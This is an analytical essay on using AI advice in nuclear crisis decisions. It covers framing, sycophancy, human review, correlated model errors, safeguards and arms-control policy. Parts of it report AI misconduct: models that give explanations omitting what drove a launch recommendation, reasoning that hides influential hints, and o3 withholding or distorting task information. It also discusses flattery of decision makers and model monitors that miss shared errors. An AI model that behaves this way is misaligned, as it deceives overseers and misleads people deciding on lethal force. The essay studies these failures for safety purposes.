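A president facing a possible attack chooses from options that other people have written. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, by Post, Slovic and McDermott, argues that a limited nuclear strike can look acceptable beside a much larger one, even if it would be unacceptable on its own. Post saw such lists of options firsthand when he worked as a nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM.

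In one study, people imagined a war with Iran that American leaders expected to win. They could continue the ground war or use a nuclear weapon to end it quickly and save American soldiers. When the researchers added the option of a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians alongside one that would kill two million, more people chose to use nuclear weapons. Overall, 37.4 percent changed their preference.

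The 37.4 percent figure may include people who had already chosen the larger strike and switched to the smaller one, so it isn't necessarily the share who newly accepted nuclear use. Someone who refused to kill two million people but would kill 100,000 may be applying a consistent, if terrible, standard.

A cleaner test would start with the ground war and the smaller strike, then add the larger strike. If the smaller strike became more popular, only the comparison with the larger one could explain it, because neither of the original options would have changed.

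An AI could make an option look moderate by listing it beside more extreme ones, without recommending anything. Suppose an officer asks a model for "nuclear response options" and gets strikes that would kill 50,000, 800,000 and 5 million people. The first now looks like the moderate choice. If the officer had asked for "ways to respond", the list might have included a call to the other government, moving the bombers to safety, a conventional attack and the strike that would kill 50,000. That strike would then be the most extreme option. The officer may not realize how much the word "nuclear" in the request affected the comparison.

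The tone of a model's summary could also matter. Post and colleagues report that 89 percent of their military respondents expected to feel a high level of anger after a serious escalation against the United States, while 29 percent expected a high level of fear. Earlier research links anger to risk-taking, so a summary that emphasized the insult might make a strike more likely even if it reported the same facts.

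They want advisers to describe the consequences of each option vividly, and to present nuclear options together with conventional ones and the option of not responding. That would be an improvement, but the presentation still wouldn't be neutral. Describing the victims of an American strike in detail would encourage a president to wait, while describing the victims of an incoming attack would encourage action, and somebody has to decide how much space each gets.

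### Asking the model why

A leader suspicious of a recommendation might ask for the reasons behind it. In Tao Burga's experiment, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs after an AI adviser's warning, and five of its nine explanations left the warning out. Anyone who relied on one of those five explanations would have examined the other indicators and missed the warning that had changed the decision.

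This can happen without any intent to deceive. A model generates an explanation much as it generates other text, and a plausible justification for a strike would mention troop movements, whether or not they affected the model's choice.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reliably shows what influenced the models' answers. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better or worse. In tests that OpenAI published with Apollo Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes withheld or distorted information that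 mattered to its task.

The model's explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. But to find out what caused a recommendation, staff would do better to remove one piece of information and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. Burga could identify the adviser's influence because he had also run GPT-3.5 without the adviser. In a real crisis, staff would first have to guess which input to remove, out of perhaps thousands.

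### Human advisers do this too

Human advisers have long flattered leaders. They also argue for their own service's weapons, put the option they want between two worse ones, and give reasons that aren't their real ones. If a president can cope with all that, a sycophantic model may not pose a new problem.

Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this view when they showed 801 people supportive or critical replies about an imagined quarrel. They told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The label did not significantly change how much the reply affected people's judgment, though they trusted the supposed human more. A colonel who always agrees with the president could therefore do at least as much harm as a chatbot that always agrees.

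It's harder to say whether AI would add to the flattery a president already gets. Models were much more supportive than Reddit users, but Reddit users lose nothing by telling a stranger that he behaved badly, while a president's aides may lose their jobs for criticizing the president.

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, an article for Harvard Business Review, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's stock price and then consult either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. The participants were senior people making a real forecast, but only about one company's stock, and sycophancy may not explain the difference.

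In practice, a president would probably face both kinds of influence at once. An aide who suspects that the enemy is bluffing might ask a model, get an answer that supports this view, and go into the briefing more confident. The president may know that this aide tends to underestimate threats and allow for that, but wouldn't know to allow for the model's influence as well.

Models have one advantage over human advisers in that a government can test a model for flattery in advance, whereas few generals would agree to such a test. The government could give a model the same thousand invented crises twice, once with a note that the president favors a strike and once with a note that the president favors waiting, and count how often the advice changes.

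## What a human in the loop can and cannot correct

With a human in the loop, no action follows unless a person approves it. For nuclear use, that person is normally the head of state. Human approval is the usual answer to warnings about slanted, flattering or manipulated AI advice. This works only if the person has evidence from outside the system, has time to weigh it, can recognize a bad recommendation, and is free to reject it.

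### What a useful veto requires

The officers who doubted the Greenland radar in 1960 reportedly had evidence of their own, since they knew that Khrushchev was in New York. Their successors may have less independent evidence if software merges the sensor data and summarizes the intelligence, because nearly everything on an officer's desk will have passed through it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it didn't exist. If a model's summary mentions that 20 launchers have left their bases but omits the notice of a planned exercise, a president who reads it is unlikely to ask whether an exercise was planned.

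A government can keep some sources separate from the software, such as a radar display that shows unprocessed data or an ambassador whom staff can phone. That would help, but the government has to keep paying for these sources between crises, and its staff have to remember to use them during one.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt supporters' claim that AI in early warning would give leaders more time, because even a very accurate system will sometimes report missiles that don't exist, and nobody can predict when. One such mistake could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check every alarm. If the software saves three minutes and checking its output takes four, the president has a minute less than before.

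Officers had to check alarms before AI too, so only the extra checking that AI requires counts against it, and officers can do some of that while the president is joining the call. A president can also decide not to launch before the missiles land, and retaliate later, if at all. The objection that checking takes too long is strongest for software whose reasoning nobody can follow, since officers can't check it quickly however many of them there are.

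Superiors can also leave people too little time by rushing them. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports by two Israeli magazines, based on anonymous military sources, about software that suggested bombing targets in Gaza. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was male. Another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. A nuclear launch would be one decision rather than thousands, but analysts who review a daily stream of suspicious movements could face similar pressure. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. Staff usually have months to review a plan, so any rush would come from their own organization.

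Someone who needs advice on a question can sometimes still judge the answer. An analyst who could never search 10,000 satellite photographs for a missile launcher can look at the one photograph the software picked out and see a milk truck. People are also good at catching some errors that only machines make. But no photograph can settle whether the enemy's leaders intend to attack, so an analyst has no comparable way to check the software's judgment about that.

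A president is freer than anyone to reject advice, since no one can overrule the president's decision. Officers lower in the chain of command have more to lose by rejecting it. An officer who overrides the software and is wrong will take the blame personally, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, while one who follows it can blame the software.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows mathematically that a person may sensibly defer to AI even when their own judgment is better, because using that judgment takes effort. Suppose an officer's own analysis would be right 80 percent of the time and the software 75 percent. If a right answer is worth 100 points to the officer and the effort of the analysis subtracts 10, doing the analysis yields 70 points on average and copying the software yields 75. The paper proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions, which in this example would have to exceed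 5 points. In a military command, a promotion board that didn't punish reasonable overrides might have a similar effect.

Probably nobody in the chain meets all four conditions. The president has the freedom but little time or independent evidence. An analyst may have both, but Pogrebna and Paul's participants noted that hierarchical cultures can silence dissent.

### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

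In most experiments on people working with AI, the person makes the final decision, as a human in the loop would. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.)

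Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
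| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, a specialist on North Korean politics might benefit from an AI's assessment of what the country's leader intends, but might only make the output of good missile-tracking software less accurate.

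The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and finds the same pattern in 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

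In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They noticed that only 10 of its 74 papers included experiments where participants saw the right answer after each case, so most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. With this feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, though the difference could be due to chance. This is less encouraging for nuclear warning, where crews get feedback about test launches but not about attacks.

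These averages also count every mistake equally. Suppose software gives the right advice in 97 crises out of 100, and one of its three errors would start a nuclear war. A human reviewer prevents that error but wrongly overrules the software in four other crises, where the only harm is that some bombers take off late. Accuracy falls from 97 to 94 percent, yet almost everyone would want to keep the reviewer. The experiments don't show whether real reviewers would catch the errors that matter most. A veto can stop a strike, but it can't supply a warning that the software failed to give.

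### Two systems that make the same mistake

Asking a second AI system to check the first is less useful if the two tend to make the same errors. Suppose each system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in the same case once in a million cases. But if the second gives a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, both are wrong once in 2,000 cases, which is 500 times as often.

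The last column below shows how strongly their agreement would then indicate an attack. It assumes that the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 before any alarm and that neither system ever misses an attack. An alarm from one system, considered by itself, would raise that chance to 9 percent.

| How often the second system errs when the first does | Both err together | Chance of a real attack when both raise an alarm |
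| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 17% |

In the bottom row, the second opinion raises the chance that an attack is happening only from 9 to 17 percent. A president who assumed the systems were independent would be almost certain of an attack that probably wasn't happening.

Nobody has published the equivalent figure for nuclear warning software, but language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Unlike the measure in the table, this one leaves out cases where only one model was wrong.

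Shared errors also limit what a vote among models can do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority answer was right for only 84 percent. The best single model scored 91 percent. Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

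A second model still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models also improved reliability, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models' errors were independent.

Models share errors partly because they learn from the same text. Suppose a widely copied news story mistakes a truck that carries conventional missiles for a nuclear launcher. Two companies that train on the public web will probably each collect dozens of copies, and both their models may learn the wrong label. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests two other causes. Training on human ratings may push models toward similar habits, and most models use the same basic design.

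Spiro found that the forecasting errors of three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. That figure probably overstates the problem, because when an event surprises everyone, all sensible forecasters will have given it a low probability and will appear to have made the same error.

Kim and colleagues report that more accurate models share more of their errors, as does *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Perhaps better models make fewer mistakes of their own, and most of the rest come from gaps and falsehoods in the text they all learned from. If so, two excellent models could be worse at catching each other's errors than two mediocre ones.

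Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this similarity is real. Much of the apparent shared error disappeared when they allowed for some questions being harder than others, since models can fail the same question simply because it is hard.

Why two models make the same mistake makes little difference to the danger a president faces. If an unusual missile test fools both models because it really looks like an attack, the president still gets two wrong warnings. The reason matters more for finding a remedy. When the evidence itself is misleading, a model from another company won't help, but a radar or a phone call to the other government might, because each supplies different evidence.

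A command that does want two models can at least choose a dissimilar pair. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared error beyond chance as the most similar pairs. That reduction is useful, but even the least similar models were far from independent.

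### Ways of dividing the work

One simple safeguard is to make people record their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar ideas on 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Some chose before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some got it only if they asked. Overall, these participants relied on wrong advice less than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But they still followed wrong advice in some cases where they would have done better on their own, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

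Answering first didn't fully protect the West Point cadets from wrong advice either. Even so, writing down an estimate first takes only seconds and leaves a useful record. If an officer writes "15 percent", reads the software's estimate of 70 percent and then reports 60 percent, a superior can see that most of that number came from the software. The record helps much less if the officer's first estimate is based on a summary by the same software.

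The evidence on displaying the AI's uncertainty is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence reduced reliance on wrong advice, but across the experiments in the 2024 review, neither confidence figures nor explanations made a significant difference. A reanalysis by Berger and colleagues may explain why. It found that explanations were associated with good results when people also learned the right answers, and with bad results when they didn't. This is only a correlation, since none of the experiments varied the feedback, but it makes sense that explanations help most when people can find out whether the explanations are reliable.

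Sources are probably more useful than confidence figures in a nuclear briefing, because staff can check them without a track record. If a claim is marked "One radio intercept, no other source", they know what to look for next. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that breaking advice into steps can help with difficult tasks when the AI is misleading, provided that people consider each step. A warning could list four claims separately: an object was detected, it is a missile, it is heading for a predicted target, and the launch was deliberate. The president could then see that the radar supports the first three but not the last.

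Tao Burga's launch experiment gives some support for training on simulated failures. One early mistake by the adviser seemed to protect people from its later bad advice, though perhaps only because they had stopped listening. Berger and colleagues examined three studies with detailed records and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. A simulator can provide those signals within seconds. Exercises should also include cases where the software is right and the officer's first instinct is wrong, or crews may learn to distrust everything. Amoroso and colleagues call the goal "reflective skepticism", rather than mere familiarity with the procedure.

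A command could also assign someone to argue against the recommendation. The best evidence for this comes from panels of AI advisers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 percent of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

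The dissenters in that experiment disagreed because they had reached a different answer. An officer ordered to object may be easier to ignore, since everyone knows objecting is part of the job. But the order also lets a junior officer contradict a general without risking a career.

A second language model doesn't risk a career by criticizing the first, but it may be too lenient. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A critic model should therefore come from a different family and, ideally, see evidence that the first model didn't.

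AI could also ask questions instead of making recommendations. In *Engaging with AI*, reflective questions prompted users to think more critically, though users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Users received these questions in addition to the AI's suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of questions alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. This gives some indirect support for having AI ask questions instead, though other features of those experiments could explain the result.

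Questions can steer people too. "How many bombers will we lose if we wait?" and "What else could explain this radar track?" are both fair, but a president who hears only the first is more likely to act. An officer could write the list of questions in peacetime, when colleagues have time to argue about what it leaves out, and use the software only to find evidence relevant to each one.

### Whom to train and test

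The US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program and can remove anyone whose health or behavior raises doubts. Presidents instead get their authority by winning an election, and no officer can make them take a test or attend a drill. They have rarely taken part in nuclear exercises.

Most of the training therefore has to go to the staff. Analysts and duty officers are also the people most likely to use the software directly and to have time to question it. Balis and O'Neill argue that future commanders must understand enough about AI to challenge it as well as work with it, but that better training won't be enough unless armed forces change how their headquarters make decisions. An officer who has learned to doubt the software still needs someone to report the doubt to, and a briefing format that allows for it.

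A command should test its officers and software together and compare the results with those of each alone. If it asks only whether the software helps the officers, the answer will probably be yes, as it was on average in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews. But it could miss that the officers are making the results worse than good software would achieve alone. The tests should also count false warnings accepted and true warnings rejected separately, because a crew that rejected every warning would accept no false ones while missing every true one.

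The safeguards may also help some people less than others. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that made people think gave the most help to those who already enjoyed mental effort. A command could consider this trait when choosing watch officers, but voters are unlikely to consider it when choosing a president.

Leaders can still prepare modestly. A new president could spend half an hour learning to ask which parts of a warning came from software, what evidence doesn't depend on that software, and what the country would lose by waiting ten minutes. The defense secretary and the other advisers on the emergency call can rehearse much more often, with someone standing in for the president. The stand-in won't behave exactly as the president would, but the advisers can find out whether they can answer those questions in time.

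## Whether AI should advise nuclear decision makers, and the rules so far

The dispute is about how much help people should take from AI when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Almost nobody argues in public that a machine should make that decision. Governments have agreed on very little beyond keeping the final decision with humans.

### The case for using it

Robert Peters runs a national security center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) accepts that people should never hand the decision to a computer. But he wants Pentagon planners to use language models to estimate how an adversary would react to each possible U.S. action.

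In Peters's example, American planners are considering destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. They give a model profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed objectives and the forces on each side. The model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that China does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters made these numbers up, but they show why such a model is attractive. A planner who thought of the raid as an ordinary conventional strike might drop it after seeing a 12 percent chance of nuclear retaliation.

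Peters would treat the forecast as one input among several. He concludes that if models can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. That's hard to dispute, but nobody has shown that models can do this, and there is no record of Chinese responses to strikes on Hainan to check the forecast against.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a similar exercise with more modest aims. The researcher runs a language model hundreds of times through scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and says the goal is exploration, not prediction. If 10 runs in 100 end with a nuclear strike on Guam, he has learned how the model behaves under his instructions, and perhaps found a route to nuclear war that nobody had considered. Planners can then debate whether that route is realistic without accepting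 10 percent as the probability of a strike.

Officials at US Strategic Command put more weight on speed, as Gen. Cotton did in his 2025 Senate testimony. Peters quotes that testimony just after Shanahan's warning that greatly accelerating nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. The two views are compatible if Cotton meant that staff would work faster and leave the president more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists that possibility among AI's potential benefits, since software could process large volumes of satellite and radar data quickly.

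### Limited use, or none

Other specialists would decide task by task whether to allow AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees opportunities in planning, predictive maintenance and keeping the weapons safe and secure, but puts avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgment ahead of efficiency. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* sorts possible uses by risk and rules out automated retaliation.

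A former American nuclear war planner who helped design decision tools for presidents makes a similar argument in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026). He calls decision support "a tool" and decision replacement "a surrender of sovereignty". For the most dangerous AI systems, he wants rigorous testing before use, a record that auditors can follow, a named person who remains accountable, and two people in control where harm would be irreversible.

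Approving AI for specific tasks is difficult because the tasks tend to grow. Suppose a command tests software that counts missile launchers in photographs, and the software passes. A year later the supplier adds a sentence to each report explaining why the launchers have probably moved. Officers like the new sentence, and no one thinks of it as a new system. But the software is now judging intent, which the test never covered. Approval has to apply only to the task that was tested, and someone has to notice when that task changes.

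Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association would go further. In July 2026, quoting other specialists, he told a Vatican assembly of Nobel laureates, AI company staff and nuclear experts that language models are still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He said their unpredictability "cannot be tolerated in nuclear operations", according to the association. He conceded that the few people with authority to order a launch may behave irrationally, but he sees that as a reason not to add computer hallucinations to the problem.

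A May 2026 article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, calls the "decision support" defense "dangerously misleading". It claims that language models tend to escalate conflicts, which is too sweeping, since models in the published tests ranged from almost never to almost always using nuclear weapons. It argues more convincingly that advice can look cautious and still risk escalation. For example, a model might recommend quietly dispersing bombers as the least escalatory option, and the other side might mistake this for preparation to attack.

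Shanahan appeals to the precautionary principle, under which anyone who wants to add a risky technology has to show that it's safe. He wants leaders to examine conventional sensors, intelligence systems and ordinary information networks as well as nuclear systems. If governments waited for that examination to finish, his position would amount to a moratorium, probably a long one.

Anyone who wants to exclude AI also has to specify what to exclude. Rule-based software has merged warning data for years, and removing it could make warning worse. A ban on language models in the president's briefing would be clear, but it wouldn't affect an analyst who used one three steps earlier. A ban on using them for any intelligence about nuclear rivals would cover that analyst too, but it would have major drawbacks, and agencies would struggle to enforce it on their own staff.

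The two cautious camps both end up excluding software that judges whether an enemy means to attack. A command that admits only software that has passed a realistic test must exclude it, because nobody can run such a test. The camps still disagree about detection software, which can be tested realistically and which there is much less reason to exclude.

### Do the saved minutes reach the president?

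Whether faster analysis gives the president more time depends on which step gets faster. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Staff finish analyzing the satellite data at minute 4, and radar picks up the missile at minute 10. Officers take three minutes to compare the satellite and radar data, and two more to get the president on the line and explain. Sending the order and launching take five minutes, so the president has from minute 15 to minute 25 to decide.

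| What changes | President's time |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 minutes |
| Software cuts the satellite analysis from 4 minutes to 1 | 10 minutes |
| Software cuts the comparison with radar from 3 minutes to 1 | 12 minutes |
| The same, but staff spend 2 minutes checking the software | 10 minutes |
| The comparison takes 1 minute, but the rival's missiles now arrive 5 minutes sooner | 7 minutes |
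| Officers call the president before radar confirms, without AI | 19 minutes |
| The same, with the 1-minute satellite analysis | 22 minutes |

The second row shows the main weakness in the argument for speed. The radar can't detect a missile until it rises over the horizon, so finishing the satellite analysis early just means waiting longer for the radar. Software gives the president more time only if it shortens a step that everyone else is waiting for.

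The last two rows look much better, but nine of the twelve extra minutes come from calling the president earlier, which needs no AI. The drawback of calling earlier is that the president would also hear about false alarms that radar would have dismissed.

In the fifth row the software still helps, since without it the president would have only five minutes. But the software might be part of the reason the rival moved its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI that finds and tracks a country's nuclear forces could make that country doubt its forces would survive an attack. It might respond by building more weapons, moving them closer or preparing to fire them sooner. Any of these could take away more time from the country using the AI than the software had saved.

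AI might also create emergencies. US and Chinese security experts whose dialogue informs official talks described such a scenario in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In their scenario, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and Washington or Beijing has minutes to work out whether the other government attacked.

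Some critics overstate the problem. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes systems in all nine nuclear-armed states as "specifically engineered to compress the interval between detection and decision". No public evidence supports a claim that broad. The interval includes the staff's work and the president's thinking, and supporters of AI want to shorten only the staff's work.

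Their best argument is Correll's, about early signs of change before any launch. If software spotted preparations three days early, the president would gain far more than any row in the table offers. But the evidence would be weaker, because preparations for an attack and preparations against one can look alike. The president would also face the new choice of whether to disable the missiles before anyone fires them. The New Republic warns that AI will make such strikes easier to choose. A president could instead use the three days to telephone the rival's leader, and the software doesn't affect which option the president prefers.

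The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove the ten-minute limit and give governments more time to decide. Supporters of prompt launch reply that an attack might destroy the land-based missiles or kill the president before the country could retaliate. This objection is serious, but it is weaker for a country with missile submarines hidden at sea and a clear line of succession.

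### Compared with the process that exists now

Supporters of AI advice can fairly say that critics compare AI with an ideal rather than with the existing process, which has produced some alarming mistakes. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into NORAD's live computers, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the warning sites, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert.

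In that episode a machine made an error and a human corrected it, so it makes little sense to compare AI with humans. The danger depends on how often false alarms occur and how often people fail to stop them. Suppose the present system produces ten serious false alarms a decade and people fail to stop one in 1,000. The expected number of disasters is 0.01 per decade. Now suppose new software halves the false alarms to five, but officers trust it more and fail to stop three in 1,000. The expected number of disasters rises to 0.015, even though the supplier would advertise the drop in false alarms as an improvement. Halving the false alarms makes people safer only if the share that people fail to stop less than doubles.

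The same reasoning can favor using AI. If officers stayed as skeptical as before, the software would halve the risk, and refusing it would be more dangerous than using it.

Forecasts of intent are harder to compare. Human analysts have a poor record here, as the KGB's search for signs of a coming American attack showed. A model and a group of experienced analysts could both judge old crises, but the model's training data probably includes how those crises ended. A fairer test would use records that have never been public, or crises still in progress, with both sets of predictions sealed until the outcome is known. A few dozen such tests would make Peters's claim much easier to assess. Most would involve non-nuclear crises, though, so even if the model clearly did better, its reliability in a nuclear crisis would remain in doubt.

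### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step.

The promise covers only the decision to strike. A president could read an AI summary, accept an AI estimate that an attack is 67 percent likely, pick an option that an AI drafted, and order a strike. This would still keep the promise, because a human made the decision.

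An older pledge, made by Britain, France and the United States in 2022, goes further. The three governments promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" includes advice. But they didn't define how much involvement is enough, and an analyst who skims a machine's summary before forwarding it is involved in some sense.

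US law is narrower. A defense act signed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires deliberate human action. This policy covers how a decision is carried out but not the advice that precedes it.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable. It also set a 90-day deadline for updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). A program that writes intelligence summaries isn't a weapon system, so even a strict directive might not apply to it.

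Russia has not publicly backed the American and Chinese position on human control, according to Головне в Україні's *США, Китай і Росія готують переговори про ШІ та ядерну зброю*, a Ukrainian news report based on the South China Morning Post. Formal limits could restrict Moscow's freedom of action, and Russia already has Perimeter, a partly automated retaliation system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any state might also resist such limits because automation could make its nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would carry out a threat, but has less reason to doubt that an automated system would.

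The UN General Assembly took up the subject in December 2025 with Resolution 80/23. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article from Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site that deserves some caution, describes the resolution as calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command and prohibiting AI from starting a strike on its own. "Prohibiting" is too strong, since such resolutions aren't binding. The article also reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to its vague wording, which could mean they voted against it or abstained. A ban on AI starting a strike would still leave a government free to have AI recommend one.

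The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members were due to hold a review conference in 2026, offers another forum. As part of the review process, the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes have been consulting privately on reducing AI risks, according to Pravda.Ru, which cites the Arms Control Association. Non-nuclear states have no part in those talks. The treaty also could not easily bind India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined it, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

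Two summits in late 2026 added little on AI advice. After Trump and Xi met in September, the Chinese account included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control" but did not mention nuclear weapons. The American account announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The channel might help in the crisis the US and Chinese experts described, because each side could ask the other whether it had lost control of a system. War on the Rocks notes that neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification.

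Chinese, Russian and American negotiators spent weeks before a November summit in Shenzhen discussing limits on AI in nuclear command, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. A source in the South China Morning Post's report thought a deal would be easy because it would mostly repeat existing positions. On 19 November the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing about AI. The leaders set no time frame for the dialogue, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

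Russian reluctance could explain the omission, or the leaders may just have wanted a short statement. But if three governments couldn't include a sentence that two of them had already agreed to, a detailed agreement on AI advice seems unlikely soon.

Days before Biden and Xi's statement, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) criticized existing initiatives for not adequately addressing AI decision support. That criticism still holds two years later. NTI (2025), based on interviews with 32 experts, raises the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" when technology can corrupt the information that human relies on.

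### Why limits on advice are hard to verify

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026. It allowed inspectors to visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. Counting worked because missiles are large and take a long time to build. An officer can open and close a language model within seconds, so an inspector could easily miss its use.

An inspector who got access to the computers and found a model still could not tell how the staff used it, because the same model might both write maintenance schedules and assess a rival's intentions. To find out, the inspector would have to read the staff's questions and the warning data, which no nuclear state would show a rival. And if an analyst had rewritten the model's text in her own words, there might be no evidence that she had used it.

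Governments may not know where their own analysts use language models, and a state that hasn't recorded this can't honestly declare it to anyone else.

The former planner writing in Townhall calls unverifiable arms control "theater" and would limit treaties to things outsiders can observe, such as military deployments and prohibited missions. That's sensible for many weapons, but verification matters most when a country would lose out by obeying a rule that its rival breaks. If a model is bad at judging intent, a country that stops using it for that purpose gains even if its rival keeps using it. Governments could adopt many limits on AI advice unilaterally, for their own safety, although fear of falling behind may stop them.

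### Turning the principle into procedures

*Arms Control Today* published two articles on the problem in November 2026. One, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several proposals try to do that, but most would protect the launch process better than the advice decision makers receive.

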